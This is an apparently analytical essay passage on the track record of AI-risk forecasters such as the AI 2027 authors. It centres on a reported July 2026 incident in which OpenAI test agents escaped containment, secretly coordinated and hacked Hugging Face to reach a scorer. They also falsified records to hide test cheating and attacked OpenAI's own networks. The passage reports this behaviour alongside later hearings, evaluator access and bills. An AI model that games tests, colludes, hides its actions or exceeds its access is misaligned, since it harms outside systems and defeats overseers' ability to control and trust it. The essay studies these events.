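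He overestimated how fast companies would build chip factories but underestimated chatbot use. He expected hundreds of millions of regular users by 2026 and now puts the figure in the billions. Errors in both directions are some evidence that he is not a habitual alarmist. The grader had the impression that his technical claims were more accurate than his claims about society. Warnings about AI takeover depend on both kinds of claim, because they include predictions of how companies and governments will respond.

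### Grading AI 2027

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo published *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* for the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo founded. They compared how fast each measure had moved with its pace in the AI 2027 scenario. A change that took twelve months instead of the predicted six would have a pace of 50%. Overall, they estimated that progress was about 65% as fast as predicted.

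| Measure | AI 2027 | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, by mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's lead over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The overall figure depends on how the authors combine the measures. Averaging by category gives 58% to 66%. Counting each of the 15 predictions once gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%, but 7 of the 15 concern computing power. The authors chose the lower category average because they consider computing power less informative about AI timelines than more direct signs of capability. They also rated most of their non-numerical predictions as on pace, but some were easy. For example, they admit that their description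 of how companies train a model to follow written rules was already true when they published it.

The score for one prediction depends on which version of it counts. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures the length of coding tasks that a model can complete at a given success rate, based on how long the tasks take skilled people. At 80% success, this length grew 1.04 times as fast as on a central path in the authors' 2025 model. But the graph they published contained an error, and progress was only 0.66 times as fast as on that graph. The corrected path may be the better guide to what their model implied, but a public track record should use the published graph because that is what readers saw.

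*Uplift*, the amount by which AI speeds up AI research, is the hardest measure to grade and one of the most important, because the scenario's sudden acceleration in 2027 depends on it. Second Thoughts (2026), a newsletter, pointed out that Kokotajlo and Lifland had scored uplift at only 17%. They replied that this was mostly because they had since lowered their estimate of uplift at the start of 2025. They thought it had grown about as fast as expected from that lower starting point, and the newsletter added corrections. But a lower starting point still delays the date when AI can take over the research. Nobody observes uplift directly. In a METR trial with early-2025 tools, programmers took longer when they were allowed to use AI, while the median estimate in a survey of Anthropic's staff was that AI doubled their coding speed.

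Later in 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) regraded the scenario and put progress at 70% to 90% of the predicted pace, with about 75% as a working figure. At that rate, AI able to replace a company's programmers would arrive in mid-2027. Revenue growth probably explains part of the improvement, but the authors also dropped some old predictions, including the mid-2025 test scores, which had been among their worst misses. Comparing the two gradings therefore does not reliably show whether progress sped up. The authors also acknowledged two new misses: China had apparently not merged its AI projects into one national effort, and a survey of how much the public thinks about AI had shown no change. They called the survey result their biggest predictive error.

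Outsiders have mostly scored *AI 2027* as generously as its authors have, or more so. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) judged in the autumn of 2025 that reality was about one month behind the scenario, but noted that these were the easiest predictions to check. The *AI 2027 Tracker* (2026), run by someone with no ties to the authors, follows 53 predictions. In April 2026 it rated 27 as confirmed, ahead or on track, 4 as behind, and 22 as too early to call. Its owner noticed that predictions about security and government were coming true sooner than those about general ability.

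FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) is less independent, because its forecasters had contributed to the scenario's original timeline. They had been the most cautious contributors, expecting superhuman coders in 2032. After finding what they called an unnerving number of parallels, they moved that date only to 2031.

Forecasters in general made some of the same errors. In a survey at the start of 2025, people predicted that the best SWE-bench Verified score would reach 88% by the end of the year, but it reached 81%. They also underestimated AI companies' revenue by about half. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that people who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to predict higher scores, but concluded that the overestimated scores gave forecasters as a whole little reason to change their views.

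### Forecast dates that moved later and then earlier

AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) lists the dates by which Kokotajlo and Lifland have forecast a 50% chance of AGI. Some of the early dates are reconstructions. For example, they inferred Kokotajlo's 2018 forecast from the 30% chance he gave to human-level AI by 2040 on Metaculus, a forecasting website.

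| When they gave the date | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 2070 | Unknown |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, when AI 2027 came out | 2028 | 2031 |
| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | End of 2030 | Start of 2035 |

In the nine months after publication, both dates moved more than two years later. Several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had postponed the end of humanity, often comparing his old most likely year with a new median. In April 2026 both men brought their dates for automated coding forward by about a year and a half, Kokotajlo's from late 2029 to mid-2028. According to FutureSearch, their main reason was that METR's measure was doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5. New coding agents had also impressed them.

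Changing a forecast when the evidence changes is good practice, and these forecasters did not always think the end was near. In 2018 Kokotajlo's date was 52 years away. But frequent revision makes a record hard to judge. If AGI arrives in 2028, admirers can cite the forecast from April 2025, and if it arrives in 2031, they can cite the one from January 2026. In either case, critics can cite the forecast that missed. A fairer method is to score the probability the forecaster gave on each day and average the scores over the whole period, so that being right briefly earns little credit.

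The authors' later forecasts also apply only if AI develops as fast as is technically feasible, without, for example, a government slowing it down. They think this is more informative than guessing how much governments will intervene, which is reasonable, but it means that they may not be counted wrong if the predicted AI arrives late. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI was still pausing some of its work on models weeks after the attack, so the condition may already have failed. The authors could reduce this problem by stating now what would count as a slowdown and how many months of delay each kind would excuse.

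### Whether anyone foresaw the July 2026 intrusion

The day after OpenAI disclosed the attack, Epoch AI's *OpenAI accidentally hacked Hugging Face* (2026) argued that the models' ability to carry it out was no surprise. Several independent tests had shown that the best models could find unknown flaws in real software and combine them to break into realistic systems. The UK's AI Security Institute had found that two of them could consistently take over a simulated company network, a task it estimated would take human experts several days. Because these tests came before the attack, hindsight bias can't fully explain Epoch AI's conclusion.

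The warning from these tests was recent, however. Epoch AI's index of hacking ability shows that the newest models were far above the earlier trend, so someone extrapolating that trend a year before would probably have expected such an attack later. AI 2027 also predicted that the ability would arrive later. It said that training an AI to code would make it a good hacker, and that by January 2027 an escaped model might be able to break into servers, copy itself and avoid detection. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that had found thousands of serious unknown flaws in software. FutureSearch compared the model with that passage and wrote that it was "easy to imagine" researchers catching a model pursuing independent goals by January 2027, or much earlier. FutureSearch's warning is one of the closest on record, but it gave no probability.

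Epoch AI considered the models' capabilities separately from the fact that they had used them, without instructions, to cheat on a test. The uninstructed cheating also had precedents. Researchers had described many cases of *reward hacking*, in which an AI finds an unintended way to get a high score. The AI Security Institute had recently reported that a model mistakenly given an impossible task had tried to get into the testing system itself.

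Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, makes the strongest claim that people foresaw the attack. In *The Hugging Face hack was just a matter of time* (Toner, 2026), she writes that AI developers had long expected an incident like this, and that this was an open secret among them. She cites no dated prediction of such an incident. The closest is her own Senate testimony of September 2024, a very general warning that companies are trying to build machines that can outmanoeuvre any human and do not know whether they will be able to steer them. Without a dated prediction, hindsight bias could account for her claim, although she may well be right. If she is, the companies deserve more blame, because they expected an escape and still ran the tests on systems with a way out. OpenAI conceded in its own report, "with the benefit of hindsight", that some early signals could have prompted an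 earlier response.

Ajeya Cotra, who has worked on AI risk for years and helped METR investigate the attack, started with two assumptions that proved wrong, according to Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026). She assumed that a few agents had escaped separately, but learned that 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, had found a way to communicate, and that 700 of them had worked together on the attack. She also assumed that they were after the answers to their test, but they already had a way to work out any answer, and most of those that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information about the automatic scorer. She was also surprised that agents gave up their own chances in the test to help the group and that they tried to falsify their records.

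Cotra held these mistaken assumptions after the attack became public, so she can hardly have predicted those details beforehand. Cooperation on this scale is the part of the attack that matters most for judging the warners, because it is the least like an ordinary software failure. Neither Epoch AI nor Toner cites anyone who predicted it. By the standard applied to Vera Holt's warnings, the predictions on record before July described the kind of event and part of the mechanism, but gave no probability and only loose dates.

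In Techdirt, the writer Glyn Moody objects to saying that the agents went "rogue", a word he thinks makes good headlines but treats software as human and hides important issues. The word also affects the scoring. If the prediction was that an AI would turn against its makers of its own will, the July incident came close at most, since the agents were pursuing a high score on a test that OpenAI had given them. But many of the people who gave warnings argued that a system needs no malice to be dangerous, because one pursuing almost any goal may take harmful steps if these help it. The July incident fits that prediction. It would be better to score plain descriptions, such as "agents break into an outside company without instructions", and leave motive to the investigators. Moody does not use his objection to dismiss the danger, and he reports researchers' growing calls to slow AI development.

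### What the intrusion implies for loss of control and extinction

The less likely the intrusion would have been if the larger predictions were wrong, the more it supports them. Under the theory that advanced AI will escape human control, an incident like this by the end of 2026 might have had a 70% chance. Under a rival theory, that AI is dangerous only in the way other complex software is, it might have had a 40% chance, since capable agents and careless containment are enough to produce a break-in. Someone who had given the first theory a 10% chance of being true should then raise that to about 16%. If the chance of such an incident under the rival theory had been only 5%, the same event would raise the first theory from 10% to about 61%. The intrusion is therefore much stronger evidence against the view that AI could not or would not do this than against the view that there would be accidents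 but not a takeover.

The newsletter Second Thoughts argues that the warners and their main opponents make similar predictions until AI reaches something like human level in most work. Lifland replied that some evidence would distinguish the two camps earlier, but that it would need careful interpretation. If the newsletter is mostly right, even a long run of accurate near-term predictions from the AI 2027 authors would do little to show that they are right about what happens after that point.

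For the larger predictions to come true, future systems would also have to keep goals beyond a single task, hide them from people who are looking, and gain enough control that nobody could shut them down. Extinction would further require them to have both the means and a reason to kill everyone. The July incident provides some evidence on the first two conditions. The agents worked together across many separate tasks, but for the sake of a test, and Cotra found that they falsified records to fool a scoring program rather than human investigators. The incident provides almost no evidence on whether a company could lose control permanently, since OpenAI found and contained the agents, though only after the attack. For the same reason, it barely tests Yudkowsky and Soares's claim, which is about far more capable systems.

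Compared with the cheating that researchers knew of six months earlier, Cotra wrote, the July attack felt more than halfway to a full AI takeover. She expects that within six months of her late-August post, the best agents will probably be able to set up a lasting hidden operation inside an AI company. This forecast has a deadline, but it is hard to check because it concerns what agents could do, and a well-hidden operation would look the same as none. Much about the attack surprised her, so her forecast rests more on new evidence than on earlier foresight, and others can assess that evidence for themselves.

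Some also argue more broadly that sceptics have dismissed too many steps that later happened. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Discourse On The Hugging Face Incident*, Alexander recalls critics who said the warners' story needed companies to get billions of dollars of computing power by "magic". Companies then got it by ordinary means. Kokotajlo told Collier that "the sensible moderates keep getting wrecked". This is a good reason to distrust confident dismissals, but it does not show which of the remaining steps will happen. Some dismissed predictions also failed, including many for 2025.

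When Collier asked how much his 2021 record should make her believe AI 2027, Kokotajlo answered "certainly not zero, but not infinite either". He noted that the new scenario covers fewer years but includes more technological changes, such as AI systems that keep learning after their release, and so is probably harder to get right. The 2021 essay says little about whether a superintelligence would kill people. Trusting him on that question because he foresaw chatbots and agents would be a milder version of what investors did when they trusted Meredith Whitney on city debt.

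Some disputed claims have no agreed measure yet. One reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* commented that nobody can grade the claim that a model is "aligned", meaning that it reliably has the aims its developers intended, until something goes badly wrong.

### Ways to fix a prediction in advance

People who want a record that others can check have several options, which differ in cost and in who does the scoring.

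| Method | Who scores | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting website | The site's staff, under rules written with each question | Time to write precise questions | The rules may miss what people care about |
| Expert panel | The researchers who run it | Recruiting experts and surveying them repeatedly | Results take years |
| Grading one's own predictions | The forecaster | A little work each year | A temptation to be generous |
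| Grading by outsiders | Anyone | From an hour to regular work over a year | Disputes over vague wording |
| Bet | A named judge, or the two parties | The stake, and time to agree on terms | Useless for predicting extinction |

Forecasting websites and panels ask everyone the same questions, so they can show whether someone who gave a warning forecasts better than others. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel of experts, for example, predicted that AI's share of American electricity use would rise from 1% to 7% by 2030. In January 2026, the AI Futures Project invited readers to forecast that year's test scores, revenues and public opinion, so in time we can compare its members' forecasts with other people's.

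The State of AI Report (2026), an annual review of the field, makes about ten predictions each year and grades them in the next edition, giving a reason for each verdict and keeping the original wording. Of the 69 predictions graded since 2018, it counts 33 as hits, 13 as partly right and 23 as misses. It warns readers to be suspicious of the partial marks, and finds that its predictions were often right about the direction but too early. It also argues that a coin flip is the wrong comparison, because most of its predictions are about unlikely events. That is fair, but it doesn't give probabilities, so a reader can't tell whether a 48% hit rate is impressive. One open prediction, in State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026), is that an AI-led cyberattack will steal the complete weights of a closed model, meaning the numbers that make up a trained AI its owner keeps private. This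 will be fairly easy to judge if the theft becomes public.

Stating in advance what would change a verdict also helps. *Situational Awareness* (2026) is a two-year scorecard for a widely read 2024 essay that predicted AGI by 2027. It rates three predictions as on track, one as wrong, two as open and two as too early to grade, and lists the evidence that would reverse each verdict. Companies could be as explicit about their own forecasts. Anthropic has said that it expects extremely powerful AI by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* expects this forecast to be clearly refuted by the middle of that year. It also notes that Anthropic's statements don't make clear how likely the company thinks such AI is by early 2027.

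Software may make outside grading easier, but it was unreliable in the one trial that the 2025 grader of Kokotajlo's essay ran. The grader asked an AI model to find and score the essay's predictions for 2022 and 2023. The model found many of them but sometimes merged separate claims or invented their dates. Its correctness scores differed from the grader's by an average of 0.75 on a scale from 0 to 2.

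Bets put money at risk, but they force people to be precise. Tamay Besiroglu, an AI entrepreneur, bet a mathematician that within five years AI would write number theory papers good enough for a leading journal, for at most $100,000 of computing each. He wins three times his stake if he is right, so if he expects to profit, he must think the chance is above 25%. In another bet, with $1,000 at stake, the same mathematician will decide at the end of 2030 whether AI has produced any interesting mathematics.

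Someone who bets on human extinction can't collect after winning, so the other bettor has to pay first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by 1 January 2030. This amounts to a loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation, which a person might accept for many reasons, so the bet is weak evidence of how likely Yudkowsky thought extinction was.

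## What AI warners gained after the agent intrusions of 2026

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face disclosed an automated attack on its servers, and on 21 July OpenAI admitted that its own agents had carried it out after escaping from a test. Chris Painter, the president of METR, later told senators that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in that test (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Of these, 1,200 found a way to communicate, and 700 of those joined the attack. Painter also said that the agents spent days trying to hide how they had cheated on the test.

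More cases came out over the next two months. Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had also got into outside systems. CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say* reported that OpenAI's agents had also attacked the company's own networks, and that researchers had found about 18,000 messages between agents, starting in May, on an obscure German wiki. *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* (Futrelle, 2026) reported that OpenAI then confirmed its agents had reached RubyGems, a code repository that much of the software industry relies on, but called their actions there "benign".

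Nobody has reported injuries, and the damage was small compared with that of a flood or a banking collapse. But Birkland's definition of a potential focusing event includes events that only suggest future harm, and many people in Washington saw the attack as that kind of event. Because the disclosures went on for months, it is hard to tell which of the warners' gains came from the first attack and which from later ones. Most of the gains came in September or later, after METR's 26 August report showed how closely the agents had cooperated.

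### METR and Redwood inside the companies

OpenAI gave a team from METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to keep control of AI systems, six days with limited records. The commission Born sat on had legal powers, but this team saw only what OpenAI chose to show it. The team did not examine the attack on OpenAI's own networks, which fell outside the period its data covered. Kokotajlo (2026), in *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, compared this to being invited to Jurassic Park to investigate one death and being blocked from asking about the other escaped dinosaurs.

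METR's part in the investigation is weak evidence that companies reward people for correct warnings, because METR was already working with them. Its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) describes testing an OpenAI coding model before release and reviewing an Anthropic risk report. Its list of *Featured Research* includes work dated 26 June 2026 on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the July attack according to *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (Kahn and Forlini, 2026). METR also acknowledges that companies have given it access and tokens to use their models. Redwood had published research with Anthropic in 2024, but it is unclear whether it had worked with OpenAI before.

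METR also had a finished proposal. In 2025 it planned to work with AI companies on regular assessments of the risk that each would lose control of its systems. It tried this with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026, as its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes. When companies wanted outside inspectors that autumn, METR had a method and people who had used it. Kingdon's theory would predict that METR did well because it was prepared, whether or not it had foreseen the attack.

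The attack seems to have deepened METR's access. On 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, committed his company to *embedded evaluators*, outsiders who work inside a company with much the same access as an employee. Sam Altman of OpenAI said his company would do the same. Anthropic announced on 15 October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that a METR team had started. CNA reported in *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* that six METR employees had received company hardware and office space, and that METR could publish its assessments without prior approval, apart from limited redactions. A year earlier, METR had been reviewing reports that Anthropic wrote about itself.

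However, the first embedded evaluator that Anthropic named was Accenture, a consulting firm with no reputation for warning about AI. The two companies already ran a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. That relationship was apparently enough for Accenture to be chosen. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that inspectors should have no other significant business with the companies they inspect.

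OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, including METR, Apollo Research and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the agreements fell short of the employee-level access Altman had pledged. Neither company was obliged to do any of this, so either could withdraw.

### Briefings and hearings in the autumn

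For years, Congress had been hearing from people who warned about AI. MIRI, the institute where Yudkowsky and Soares work, addressed a Senate forum on "doomsday scenarios" in November 2023 (Bourgon, 2023, *Written statement*). Helen Toner spoke at a hearing for industry insiders where Josh Hawley of Missouri was the senior Republican (Toner, 2024, *Written testimony of Helen Toner*). In April 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders convened researchers who said that runaway AI could threaten humanity, according to a machine-written summary (Citizen Portal, 2026, *Sen. Sanders panelizes experts who say runaway AI could threaten humanity*).

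After the attack, the same two senators organised the main events. Sanders invited senators from both parties to a private briefing on 16 September by Geoffrey Hinton, Max Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra. Nobody from the leading AI companies was due to speak (Stan, 2026, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*). Hinton and Tegmark were already prominent before the attack. Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind modern AI, had shared the 2024 Nobel prize in physics, and Tegmark's institute had organised a famous open letter in 2023 asking for a six-month pause. Cotra was less well known, and was probably invited more for her work on METR's investigation than for any prediction, since much of what she found had surprised her.

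Hawley chaired a hearing on "rogue AI" on 30 September and said Altman had declined to appear. Three of the witnesses had warned about AI or tested for its dangers: Kokotajlo, Painter and Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research. The other two, who had done neither, offer a rough comparison. Paul Ohm, a law professor, spoke about liability, and Kurt Gaudette, from an industrial security firm, spoke about attacks on water and power companies. At least some of the demand was therefore for people who could explain the problem or suggest what to do, whether or not they had warned about it.

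Kokotajlo had the best-documented forecasting record of the five, but he hardly used it. In his five-minute statement, he introduced himself as a former OpenAI employee who had resigned partly because he lost confidence that the company would behave responsibly. He mentioned neither his 2021 essay nor AI 2027. The only earlier prediction he claimed was that people would lose the ability to follow an AI's reasoning by reading it. He then gave a 50% chance that companies will have automated the whole AI research process by the end of 2028.

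On 5 October the New York City Council questioned former employees and company representatives. Gioino (2026) reports in *It’s ‘more likely than not’ humanity loses control* that it was the first hearing of all 51 members since 2022, and that the council took the rare step of subpoenaing two witnesses, Kokotajlo and Alex Turner. Turner had left Google DeepMind in June over a contract with the Pentagon. While there, he had sent DeepMind's chief executive 25 pages of proposed contract language and oversight measures. He says Google signed while two senior executives were still evaluating his proposals.

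Three such occasions in three weeks is a much faster pace than before July, though these are only some of the many times Congress has heard about AI. The attack also gave the witnesses a real case to point to, whereas in 2023 and 2024 they could describe only what might happen. Painter could explain what his organisation had found in it. The audience changed less, because Hawley and Sanders had both been interested in the danger beforehand. Inviting these witnesses again therefore doesn't show that the attack won over anyone who had doubted them.

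### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon gained attention fastest, though reports of his resignation mention no earlier public predictions. A researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, he resigned in September with posts on X that accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and said that people in the industry sincerely believed AI could cause human extinction. Futrelle wrote that the resignation set off a new round of demands in Washington, and within a month Coxon was testifying in New York. Dugan reported in *The Wall Street Journal* that the council's speaker, Julie Menin, opened her questioning of the companies by asking about the probability of worst-case scenarios like those Coxon had described.

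Coxon told the council that humanity was "more likely than not" to lose control of AI on the current path. This gives a rough probability but no date, so nobody can score the forecast. He also said it after the July attack, so he can't claim to have predicted the attack. Coleen Rowley similarly became famous for a letter about the FBI that she wrote eight months after the 11 September attacks.

Other employees held similar views. More than 1,300 had signed an open letter that summer asking for a slowdown, and Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, publicly supported Coxon, putting the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. Unlike most of them, Coxon had resigned. An employee who resigns makes a sacrifice, so the warning is harder to dismiss as marketing, and journalists find one person's departure easier to write about than a letter with 1,300 names. He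 also left two weeks after METR's report, when editors were already looking for more on the subject.

Insider status doesn't explain every case. METR's access came from years of testing models, and Hinton's invitation came from his scientific eminence. Kokotajlo is a former insider with a track record, so his case can't show which of the two mattered. The clearest test of what a correct prediction adds would be someone who had forecast an escape like July's and had never worked at an AI company, but none of the witnesses or speakers named in reports of the autumn events clearly fits.

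People still working at the companies faced different risks. According to Dugan, the *Journal* had reported that OpenAI fired researchers for allegedly sharing information about rogue agents. An OpenAI executive told the council that she did not know whether that was why they were fired, and that the company protects employees who report safety concerns. Hubinger, by contrast, said that AI could kill everyone and kept his job. His chief executive had put the chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly" at one in four, so Hubinger's warning did not embarrass the company. If the *Journal* is right, these cases match the earlier ones, in which employers punished people who exposed a specific failure more than people who predicted a general catastrophe.

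### Who received office

President Trump announced the leaders of a new Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. CNN's *Trump announces leadership of AI task force* (2026) lists them as Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; the Pentagon's technology chief; and the head of the federal personnel office. None was known for warning about AI. AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task* (2026) reports that Clayton has no background in the technology industry and that David Sacks and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, were still advising the president. Sacks had accused Anthropic of "fearmongering" to win rules that suited it, and he kept his role.

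Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* reported that Clayton's task force had 120 days to assess AI's risks and opportunities and recommend a role for the government, which would put the deadline in early February 2027. But Clayton told *The Wall Street Journal* that "the risk of not being first is high", so he seems to share the president's priorities.

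The federal centre that tests AI models gave the warners no opportunity either. On the day OpenAI disclosed the attack, Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* that the centre's director, Chris Fall, had resigned after three months. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that the White House had asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about their independence.

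California's governor, Gavin Newsom, was much more sympathetic to the AI warners but still chose other people as advisers. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) names four of the experts who advised him on new AI rules: Jason Goldman, Gillian Hadfield, Alondra Nelson and Rob Reich. Two had worked in the White House, another had advised the federal AI Safety Institute, and three are professors. None is known mainly for predicting an AI disaster. Biden had likewise chosen health officials and academics over pandemic forecasters to run his COVID-19 response. The best-known AI warners may not have wanted a government job, and some would have had to give up leading an organisation to take one.

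### What the warners asked for and what they got

The Senate witnesses and other safety researchers had asked for fairly specific measures, and by early December many of these existed as voluntary arrangements or draft laws.

| Request | Who made it | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent evaluation throughout a model's development | Hobbhahn | Voluntary programmes at Anthropic and OpenAI; compulsory versions in several bills |
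| More public information about capabilities, safeguards and incidents | Painter, Kokotajlo | METR may publish its findings on Anthropic; wider reporting rules in several bills |
| Much less computing power for AI research, for example a tenth instead of half | Kokotajlo | Powers to set limits in one House draft and in California's recommendations |
| Slower development | Alex Mallen of Redwood | Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks |
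| Strict liability when agents cause serious harm | Ohm | A related rule in one House draft |

The White House accord of 29 September covered only part of the first request. Altman, Amodei and Elon Musk signed it with the heads of Google, Meta and Nvidia. The accord is voluntary and mainly concerns internal and external auditors, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reported that at a meeting on 3 December, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to aim for a board review by the end of January. Richard Blumenthal, a Democratic senator, pointed out that a company that is only "morally bound" can stop being bound whenever it likes.

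The signatories also show that a record of warnings counted for little at that meeting. Amodei and Musk had publicly warned of catastrophe, while Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang were better known for playing down such fears; all four were there because of the companies they ran.

Hawley's hearing ended without agreement on next steps, according to Krishnan (2026) in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*. Hawley wanted AI companies to face the same liability as other manufacturers, a position closer to Ohm's than to Kokotajlo's. Eleven AI bills cleared House committees over the summer, but none had reached the floor by mid-September, according to Saxena (2026) in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*.

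The fastest response in Congress did not address the warners' main point. Two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the AI Kill Switch Act, which would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to slow or stop an AI system. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers only systems that a company offers to others and excludes incidents during structured testing. The July attack began in a test of an unreleased model, so the bill would probably not have covered it. Hobbhahn had been arguing that the danger starts inside the companies, before release.

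Later drafts came closer. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, rate the SAFE AI Act as the strongest of three serious proposals. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs published its outline on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The Act would place government evaluators inside companies and test models before internal use as well as release. It would also let the federal testing centre limit growth in models' capabilities or in the resources companies use to develop them, which could include the computing power that Kokotajlo wants to restrict. It has one Republican sponsor, and most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law. If Congress passed it in March 2027, they would take effect in September 2028, three months before the date by which Kokotajlo sees a 50% chance of automated AI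 research.

California may move sooner. Newsom's recommendations of 18 November include emergency shutdown orders, compulsory independent testing, and a power to limit AI systems' role in building their successors. Wiblin, who wants the state to adopt them, explains in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that the limit could mean capping the computing power a company gives to AI-led research, which is very close to what Kokotajlo asked the Senate for. The recommendations are not law, but the incoming governor has promised to pursue them.

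It is hard to credit Kokotajlo with any of this. Amodei had called for slower progress nearly three weeks before Kokotajlo testified, and many researchers had asked for limits on AI-led research before that. Warners seem to have influenced which ideas legislators now consider, but the proposals came from a whole community, and no single person can claim the SAFE AI Act as Warren can claim her consumer bureau.

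Amodei came closest to having his own proposals adopted. On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed principles for legislation, including a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a powerful new model to help build the next. Anthropic already waits 14 days, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), and has paused the general release of new frontier models. Amodei was warning about AI long before July, but his power to adopt such measures comes from running the company.

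AiSeek's news item *Trump Administration Imposes New AI Safety Rules* (2026) claims that the administration made incident reporting compulsory on 9 October, after an Anthropic model entered government networks without permission, but that the penalties are unclear. In December, AP still listed compulsory reporting among the proposals before Congress, so any such rule probably has less force than a law.

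Voters are pushing in the same direction as the warners, though not necessarily because of them. In an AP-NORC poll in September, 64% of Americans thought AI was developing too fast. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that in November's congressional elections, which gave Democrats majorities in both chambers, 56% of voters in one exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice. Because the question combined the two subjects, some of these voters may have been thinking mainly of data centres, which people often oppose because of electricity costs. Voters also passed more than 40 local measures against data centres. According to Wiblin, about three-quarters of Californians had wanted compulsory safety testing even before the recent incidents.

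The new Congress takes over in January, but Trump can veto its bills. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that some incoming committee leaders are also resisting a special House panel on AI to protect their own committees' powers. The Hart-Rudman commissioners met the same resistance when they asked for a single homeland security committee. By December, a scandal over Huang's affair with a suspected Chinese spy and Nvidia's chip sales was already taking up much of Congress's time.

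### Charges of marketing and regulatory capture

Before July, officials and commentators often dismissed warnings about AI as alarmist. Some suspected that companies talked about danger to make their products sound powerful. Kahn and Forlini observed that OpenAI's admission was also a subtle boast about its models' abilities. Jake Williams, a security researcher, suggested that Altman's description of the test system as "highly isolated" was either an excuse or marketing, and suspected that OpenAI's controls had simply failed.

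The charge that warnings are marketing fits what a company says better than it fits actions that help its rivals catch up, such as delaying a model by six weeks or holding back releases. It also doesn't fit people like Kokotajlo, who sells no models. Warners who sell no models may have other interests. METR depends on companies for access, and an organisation that studies a danger has reason to stress it, but nobody has shown that these interests affected what METR reported.

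The charge of regulatory capture, in which companies shape rules to suit themselves, is better supported. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), Anthropic circulated a draft bill that would let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. An attack like the one in July would probably not have met that threshold. The draft would also override some state laws and let companies pay their own evaluators. Anthropic said it had been arguing for these policies since June, before the attack.

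Critics disagree about whom such rules would hurt. Sacks argued that big laboratories wanted rules so complicated that start-ups could not comply. Some bills already address this. Lieu's, for example, applies only to systems that cost more than $100 million to train and, if offered to others, earned at least $500 million in the previous year. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, made nearly the opposite objection to Amodei's plan, arguing that rules covering only the largest companies would let those companies write them. Cost and revenue thresholds don't address this objection or his complaint that Amodei had said nothing about how to control the officials who would have the power to shut AI down.

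Other critics thought Amodei's plan was too weak. Greg Casar, a Texas congressman who, with Sanders, has proposed banning superintelligence, replied that "Laws are better" than blog posts, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

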